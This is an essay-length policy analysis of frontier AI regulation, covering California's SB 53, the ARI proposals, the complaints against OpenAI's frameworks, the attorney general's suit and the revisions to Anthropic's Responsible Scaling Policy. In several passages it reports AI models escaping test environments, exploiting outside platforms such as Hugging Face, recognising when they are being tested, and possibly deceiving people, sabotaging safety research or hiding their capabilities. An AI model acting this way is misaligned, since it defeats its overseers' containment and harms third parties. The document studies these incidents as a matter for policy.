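*Risks are poorly understood and change quickly.* This still seems right. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how hypothetical risks became documented ones in the year after SB 53 passed. Models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into external databases without permission. Rules written in 2024 might well have missed these risks. But regulators now understand some of them better, and could write a fairly specific rule about, say, containing models during tests.

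*Many safety practices are still new.* In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described methods for evaluating models as ad hoc and less rigorous than those expected in older fields. It added that models can often tell when they are being tested, so tests could understate the danger. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports dozens of incidents since then in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. These incidents suggest that even containment is not a settled practice, which supports the assumption that safety practices are still new but also complicates the case for leaving containment to developers.

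*Developers are best placed to invent better safeguards.* Even critics of self-regulation accept much of this. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), acknowledges that the companies have deep technical expertise. However, a company that can invent a safeguard may not choose to use it.

*Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.* The evidence for this assumption has become stronger. ARI claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (L.A. Times, 2026) gives an estimate that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each. People who write and apply a safety framework now have a large financial stake in the company's success, though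 this doesn't show that anyone neglected safety. Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether the assumption favored rules or principles, since companies that can't be trusted with discretion may also game a rule.

*Regulators lack expertise and information.* They now have somewhat more information, because state laws require developers to send it, but expertise is still scarce. The contributors' notes in *Trust but Verify* show that one contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Three moves prove little, but the state is plainly recruiting from the same small pool as the companies it supervises.

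The case for principles depends most on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules. American states have barely tested this, because their laws don't give any official the job of judging whether a framework is adequate. The federal government made a similar judgment in June 2026 when, according to ARI, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials judged those models well.

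*Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* They can afford the lawyers. But not knowing whether the government will block a finished model is more serious, and a company might reasonably prefer a strict rule to that uncertainty.

Most of the assumptions have held up. But the advice was to combine principles with close oversight and rapid hiring, and the United States has put little of that oversight in place. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary, while bills on pre-deployment evaluations, audits and shutdown mechanisms have yet to become law. New York's law is not yet in force, and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. California recently enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, meant to create a supply of qualified outside assessors, but ARI says that an independent private market for this work doesn't yet exist.

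American states gave developers the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommended, but left out the principle for judging how developers use it and most of the people needed to apply that principle. The European Union's AI Act is closer to their design because it has a binding duty to mitigate risk and a regulator with access to the documents. Their chapter is therefore poor support for SB 53 as it stands.

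### Disclosure as a way to gather evidence

SB 53's supporters defend it differently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* summarises their case as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence base.

Bommasani and colleagues borrow the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. To address this, they propose policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and reporting of harmful events. A government that knows what developers do can design better rules and aim its limited enforcement at the right companies.

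Transparency was certainly lacking. They cite a 2024 transparency index on which major developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of their models after release.

The report's historical cases are meant to show why information matters, and tobacco is the most striking. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid to spread doubt about it. The first federal requirement, in 1966, was a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill, and weak federal regulation displaced tougher state efforts. Litigation eventually forced the companies to disclose what they knew, and the 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion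 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

Energy companies also had accurate private forecasts. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence sooner.

Their early internet example is about timing. Researchers were describing weak computer security by 1976, but officials reacted to individual incidents and made no structural reforms. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and it compromised 5–10% of all connected computers within a day. By then the flaws were hard to remove because so much depended on the original design.

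The report also gives three examples of regulation that went better. American regulators evaluate the safety of pesticides, re-evaluate them as the science changes, and allow exemptions for emergencies. California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and this has not stopped builders from putting up houses. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In one 1984 poll, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Federal officials estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades.

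These cases seem to support binding requirements at least as well as they support disclosure. The 1966 cigarette warning was itself a weak disclosure requirement, and in all three of the more successful cases, regulators told companies what to do. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call transparency insufficient without independent verification, and they don't endorse any particular bill. Building codes do fit the evidence-first argument, since they improved through trial and error. But a city can learn from many small fires and collapses, while AI regulators would have to learn from near misses. That is a good reason to require developers to report them.

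The choice of cases matters too. The tobacco and oil stories are famous because the harm turned out to be real, and a list that also included feared harms that never appeared would look less one-sided. The paper itself notes that building codes and seat belts work within one territory, whereas AI crosses borders and individuals can't opt out of its wider effects.

*Trust but Verify* applies the evidence argument to SB 53. The law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and lets government bodies verify the claims. Ziosi and her co-authors don't want the law to be "the final chapter", and say California still has to deal with testing capacity, fuller incident reports and AI systems that automate AI research.

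California may already be moving beyond SB 53. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after signing it, Newsom released recommendations, not yet law, under which the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies. Random Lengths News reports that developers would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design successor models without human input. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the aim as closing a gap in federal oversight.

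This looks like the sequence the evidence argument predicts, with disclosure first and standards later. But no one has yet shown what SB 53's reports contributed, so it is too early to credit them with much of it. The announcement's main reason was the run of escapes from testing environments, and the L.A. Times columnist thought Newsom was also testing a presidential run. SB 53 has no mechanism for turning evidence into a standard, so a legislature can keep gathering evidence indefinitely if it prefers to.

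### Factories that had to write plans

Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to plan can change what they do, even when the law doesn't specify the result. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied 14 American states whose laws required manufacturing plants to examine their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce pollution. The laws generally did not require plants to carry out those plans.

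Using data on about 31,000 plants across the country, Bennear compared changes in the states with planning laws to changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to the others, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The effect seemed to fade after about six years. One plausible explanation is that managers who were required to look for improvements found cheap ones and eventually ran out of them.

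The comparison is especially useful because plants in every state already had to report their releases to a public federal inventory, so the reduction was in addition to whatever disclosure alone had achieved. That is mildly encouraging for SB 53, which requires developers to write a plan, publish it and follow it.

I would not put much weight on the 30% for AI, though.

A plant's toxic releases can be measured every year, but an AI safeguard against catastrophe may appear to work perfectly until it fails. Plants often save money by using fewer toxic chemicals, whereas testing a model for longer usually takes more time and money. The average across thousands of plants can improve even if a few do nothing, but with six AI developers and a risk of mass casualties, one developer that does nothing is enough to leave that risk in place.

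### Minimum standards now

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law does not require developers to mitigate the risks they find. ARI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, tries to add that requirement.

The blueprint covers developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework on five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each risk, the developer would describe its tests, explain why they are sufficient, and specify which results would require it to respond or notify the government.

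So far this resembles SB 53. The main addition is a federal regulator that would set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise those standards on a fixed cycle. Government examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The developer in the previous section promised in its framework to filter out help with pathogens but didn't specify how well the filter had to work. Under ARI's plan, the regulator could set a minimum for how well such filters work, and examiners could reject the framework before the model's release.

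In an emergency, named senior officials could order a halt to the development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

One reply is that nobody knows what the standards should be. Schuett and colleagues think assessing a developer's practices is much easier than specifying them, and a regulator that guesses wrong could make good engineers spend their time on useless tests. ARI answers that standards can start from what developers have already shown to be feasible, with the regulator drawing on industry, government and independent research. That is probably realistic for containing models during tests or controlling access to weights, but much less so for deciding how much pandemic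 risk is acceptable, where the regulator's standard would really be a principle.

In that respect the two proposals are closer than their labels suggest. Both want officials inside the companies to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and both expect the requirements to become more specific. They differ mainly over how soon the government should write the specifics itself. Both would fail without competent examiners. ARI proposes giving the government special funding and hiring powers to recruit them, but Congress would have to agree to pay for this, and the examiners would have to prefer government work to working for a developer.

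ARI's plan also has a ratchet. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This would stop developers from quietly retreating from their commitments. But nobody can measure the margin with much confidence. An official who wanted to drop a worthless test would have to prove that dropping it made no one less safe, so keeping it would be easier.

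Defenders of disclosure can argue that mistakes in a binding standard are hard to undo, and the early internet is a fair example of how choices become fixed. But that example also counts against waiting, because developers are making design choices now that could also become fixed. The evidence that would settle the matter is a catastrophe, which everyone wants to avoid. A review cycle and an expiry date reduce the harm from a bad standard, but there is no comparable remedy for a mass-casualty attack.

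Critics may also fear giving politicians the power to stop a model. ARI replies that politicians already use such a power, and says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A statute would at least give developers written criteria and review by a judge. But it would protect them only if it also restrained informal pressure, because a president who can already persuade a company to hold back a model with a phone call may see little reason to go to court.

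## The legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

California has set no minimum standard for AI safeguards, so under SB 53 the state mostly enforces promises that developers wrote themselves. How much this constrains a developer depends on what it promised and how clearly.

### Which companies need a framework

SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it if they exceed both 10²⁶ operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. The compute total includes reinforcement learning, according to the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

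A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer in January 2027. A laboratory that spends billions of investors' dollars but sells very little does not have to publish or follow a framework, unless it belongs to a corporate group with enough revenue. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would cover it.

SB 53 still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But its penalty provision names only large developers, so it is unclear what happens under the law to a small developer that does neither.

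Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether the law covers a particular model, because developers don't have to publish how much computing they used. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company, and whether the company could know this before it starts training a model.

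The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, the statute's term for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident. Even at that scale, the statute excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for models that the government buys.

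### The ten topics

A framework must describe how the developer approaches each of ten topics. The table's left column paraphrases the statute, and the right column gives examples of what the statute leaves to the developer.

| Topic | What the developer still decides |
| --- | --- |
| Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
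| Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and which tests count |
| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how well they must work |
| Reviewing assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who reviews them, and what result would stop the release |
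| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Which models outsiders test, and how much access they get |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | What triggers an update |
| Securing unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to monitor for them |
| Governing the company so that it carries out these processes | Who is responsible, and whom they answer to |
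| Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How closely to watch models before release |

A framework that skipped a topic would probably not be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could seek a penalty for that alone. It is much harder to say whether two bland sentences on each topic would be enough. The statute contains no test for this, and it gives no agency a general power to write one.

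Each developer picks its own thresholds and tests, so two frameworks can both comply with the law and still be almost impossible to compare. This is in tension with the Legislature's reasons for acting. It found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

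### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Without SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy would mainly risk embarrassment. Under the statute, a large developer commits a violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The developer itself decides nearly all of what that framework requires.

To win such a case, the attorney general would have to show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework covered the model and required a particular action, and that the company didn't take that action. Company records could settle whether it took the action. But whether the framework required it depends on the meaning of text the company wrote, and the company will usually have a reading under which it complied.

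A large developer that forgets to run a test it promised in its framework violates SB 53, even if the mistake was honest, because the duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception. The law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a large developer complies with its framework, does exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

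Only the attorney general can bring such a case, but employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Developers can also change their promises. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can make a material change at any time without asking permission, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The new version may be weaker, and no official has to accept the justification.

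The 30-day period leaves it unclear which version of a framework binds a developer before the new one is published. Suppose a developer drops a testing requirement from its framework on 1 June, releases a model without the test on 5 June, and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The attorney general could argue that the published version still bound the company on the day of release, since the purpose of publication is to let others check conduct against the text. The company could reply that the statute plainly allows it to change the framework first and publish later. A cautious company would avoid this dispute by publishing the new framework before the release, and it would then be free to skip the test.

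A reader might still notice such a change, because a large developer must publish, by the time it releases a model, a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. The reader could compare that summary with the framework still on the website and see that a test was missing.

### Precise promises are easier to break

Suppose one developer promises to test its models every month but runs only 11 tests in a year, while another promises to test "regularly" and runs two. The first has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, although the first did far more testing. A company can therefore limit its legal exposure by writing vaguely, promising less than it intends to do, or removing an inconvenient promise before a release.

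Current frameworks contain both kinds of promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it assesses each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed to assigning a "risk tier" from one to three in every category, with different mitigations for each tier. This commitment is precise enough for an official to check, because OpenAI would break it by assigning a model only three tiers instead of four.

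A safety and security framework from November 2025 on the website of METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, contains an example of a vague promise. If the company that wrote it finds a risk unacceptable, it promises to "implement appropriate mitigations and then reassess the risk." Other passages describe the mitigations for each tier of risk and may be more exact. But an official would find it hard to prove a breach from this sentence alone, because someone could consider almost any safeguard "appropriate". The sentence also sets no deadline for the reassessment and doesn't rule out using the model in the meantime.

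A company's lawyers would probably prefer the second promise. Its engineers might want a more specific one, because they can't tell from the word "appropriate" which safeguards to build. Large customers may ask for detail too. This gives developers some reason to be precise, but they can give staff and customers the detail in internal instructions and private contracts and keep the public framework vague.

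The incentive follows fairly directly from the statute. It is harder to show that a particular company has acted on it, because developers also drop promises that proved pointless or that later methods have made obsolete.

### How exactly must a developer define its thresholds?

Lawmakers can reduce vagueness without choosing the safeguards themselves by setting stricter requirements for what a framework contains. Thresholds are a good candidate for stricter requirements because they determine when all the safeguards start to apply.

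SB 53 allows a developer to define several tiers of capability but doesn't require it. The developer also doesn't have to express a threshold in any particular unit, or say in advance what it will do at a capability level its models haven't reached.

The RAISE Act requires developers to describe their approach "in detail," which gives a New York official a basis for rejecting a framework that only asserts that thresholds exist. The Department of Financial Services could use its rule-making power to define what counts as detail.

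The safety and security chapter of the EU code is considerably more specific. For each systemic risk, a signatory normally has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit. The framework on METR's website has roughly this form, with capability tiers, mitigations for each tier, a way of deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and estimates of when models may reach the higher tiers.

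Suppose a developer writes that a model crosses its biological threshold if it "could meaningfully help someone make a weapon". That probably satisfies SB 53. In New York, the developer would probably also have to explain what counts as meaningful help and how it tests for it. Under the European code, the developer would need a measurable threshold. For example, it might say that a model crosses the threshold when beginners using it complete twice as many steps of a difficult laboratory procedure as beginners using only a search engine.

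The requirement that developers define a tier their models have not yet reached seems especially useful. A developer writing safeguards for a future model has no finished product or release date to protect. Once the model exists, every extra safeguard delays revenue, and the people setting the threshold know which side of it the model will fall on.

Even the European version leaves a lot to the company's discretion. A developer could set its tiers too high, or choose a measurement that understates the danger. But outsiders can criticise a number and a regulator can ask for the test results behind it, which is much harder to do with a word like "meaningfully".

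### Two documents, only one written for the law

OpenAI already had a voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In May it added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its official framework under that law and also uses for the EU code. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for compliance, according to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

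Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. A statute has its own definitions and list of topics, and a regulator wants to find each topic quickly. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and says the compliance document applies the relevant parts. If the ambitious statements in a voluntary policy became legally binding, lawyers would probably delete most of them. Separate documents let a company experiment, set itself difficult goals and admit when it missed one.

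Having two documents also lets the company decide which of its promises the state can enforce. A developer could keep its strictest commitments in the voluntary policy, where it can revise them without the justification the statute requires, and publish a framework with weaker commitments to comply with California's law. Readers of the voluntary policy may wrongly assume that the state can enforce it.

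SB 53 clearly makes the compliance document enforceable, and it may also make parts of the voluntary policy enforceable. The statute defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description fairly well. The attorney general could argue that a company can't escape the duty by giving some of its protocols a different title. OpenAI would reply that the law refers to one published framework and that the company has clearly identified which one. No court has decided the question.

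The attorney general would have a more secure case under the prohibition on misleading statements. If a developer says publicly that it follows its voluntary policy when it doesn't, that could be a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains the policy. Under the good-faith exception, however, a company would have a defence if it honestly and reasonably believed it was following the policy.

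Combining several laws in one compliance document creates a smaller problem, because it can be unclear which commitments are binding under which law. OpenAI's document covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. If OpenAI ignored its own manipulation tiers, California might argue that the company had violated its framework, while OpenAI might argue that it wrote that part only for Europe.

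### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation of this kind came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but chose to apply the associated safeguards anyway.

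The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards its framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied any violation and said it was confident it complied with SB 53.

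In its defence, OpenAI said its framework required the extra protections only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for high cyber capability alone. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card released with the model.

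If OpenAI did leave out the extra protections, whether it broke its framework depends on the reading and on the facts about autonomy:

| Can the model work independently for long periods? | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Breach | Breach |
| No | Breach | No breach |
| Nobody knows | Breach | Depends on who has to prove it |

The last row is probably the realistic one. OpenAI said, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule it out, especially since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

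OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, though it had no firm evidence that the model had reached that level. It also lacked a firm measure of autonomy, but there it relied on the proxies and left out the additional protections. A framework could prevent this inconsistency by stating that a safeguard applies unless the developer has shown that a model lacks the capability. If the framework doesn't say so, the attorney general presumably has to prove that the condition was met, and the company benefits from any doubt.

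Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's claim that its criteria were unclear. He thought the company was making it to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

That seems right as good practice, because a company that wrote its framework and had sole power to correct it has a poor excuse for not noticing an ambiguity until it matters. It is less certain as law. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading, but a court would have to decide whether that rule extends to a company's framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it and could do the same here, though a framework isn't a contract and the state is seeking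 a penalty.

If the clarification in the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days, but it had to do nothing more if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. Any developer therefore has an incentive to call a change a clarification, and an official would need to look at drafts and earlier internal decisions to tell whether the developer had labeled the change honestly.

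### A clearer promise, and a second complaint

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year, this time relying on a much clearer commitment. Forlini reports that OpenAI had committed to risk tiers in May but published none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models had no sections for the four categories.

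OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how those practices correspond to regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so testing under it could not fill that gap.

An investigator could advance this complaint by asking OpenAI whether it assigned the tiers internally. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did, the question is whether its model reports disclosed enough, because SB 53 requires them to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework. OpenAI might still argue that its Preparedness results were an adequate summary. But the company would find it harder to rely on ambiguity than in February, because the commitment names four categories and three possible answers.

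OpenAI would have avoided this complaint by promising only to "consider" each category. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when needed. But if regulators enforce only the clearest promises, other developers will learn to avoid making clear ones.

### The attorney general's response

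In February the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December 2026 the office had not announced a case under SB 53 over that release.

It did act after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. At the start of October, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in a formal investigation into the attack and other cybersecurity incidents. The office said it was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies were complying with California law.

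California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, but part of the accusation resembles the Midas Project's. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

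OpenAI said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

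The older laws have practical advantages for the state. They allow courts to order a company to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only money penalties for breaking a framework. The state can also base a claim about misleading assurances on blog posts, policies and public statements, so it matters less which document counts as the official framework.

SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the statute did not cover it and that Senator Wiener considers this a mistake. The framework duty could in principle cover failures during testing, since developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But it would cover them only if the company had made a specific promise about containing or monitoring its models, and that promise concerned risks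 on the scale SB 53 addresses.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers by law to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would then have to monitor their models even if their frameworks didn't mention monitoring.

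## Voluntary commitments and what competitors can hold each other to

Frontier developers were making safety promises long before California could fine them for breaking one. Sixteen companies agreed to the most demanding of these, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

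### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and describe how the company would keep its models below those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep a model below them, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

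Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended law goes that far. The Seoul promise also makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue anyway, which became important later.

The promise was easier to keep than it sounds because each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decided for itself whether a model had crossed one. Companies could change their approaches over time and were expected only to explain the changes publicly. They could withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do disproportionate harm, but were still expected to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The text did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept their commitments.

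Companies did at least write safety frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, count 11 companies that adopted one after Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is also the easiest place to see what happened to the idea of stopping, because the company publishes each version with a log of changes.

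### Thresholds that could halt training

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes this key sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

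By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had turned this into a procedure. Staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. If the model was notably more capable, they tested whether it was clearly below each capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If the company couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

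A model that crossed the weapons threshold required the third level of safeguards, ASL-3. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, from stealing the weights. If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

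This part of the policy seems to have worked. Anthropic put ASL-3 in place, and no pause followed. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, emphasises how much effort putting the standard in place took.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with an implied pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | General standards replace detailed safeguards; full tests every six months, up from three; a wider exception for rivals' conduct |
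| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; no implied pause; a roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | A statement that the company may still pause; more powers for an outside trust |
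| 3.4 | July 2026 | A revised threshold for automated AI research; disclosure of each redaction |

The policy was becoming less specific well before version 3.0. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes its 2024 admission that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It gave the plausible reason that rushing to test every three months left less time to improve the tests. The episode shows that a precise promise can be awkward for a company even when no law enforces it.

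### Plans, recommendations and reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the implied pause and divided its safeguards into two columns. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the second lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will promote the measures in the second column but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

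The difference is largest for AI systems that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, fund ambitious security research and publish what it finds. It recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own malicious employees could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security able to resist theft by states. Version 2.2 had required at least this much security from Anthropic itself once a model could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic replaced that requirement with the industry recommendation, but did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

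Anthropic replaced lists of controls, which it had come to consider "overly rigid" for future models, with the phrase "strong argument". In this report's terms, it replaced rules with a principle, but declined to bind itself to that principle unless its rivals also met it.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a harder goal, which the company completed in October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, ways around a model's safeguards, that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find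 them. Anthropic built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties on its biological weapons filters.

The technical work looks useful, but Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Some of its other goals only required it to start something. In its policy, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it can't reach it.

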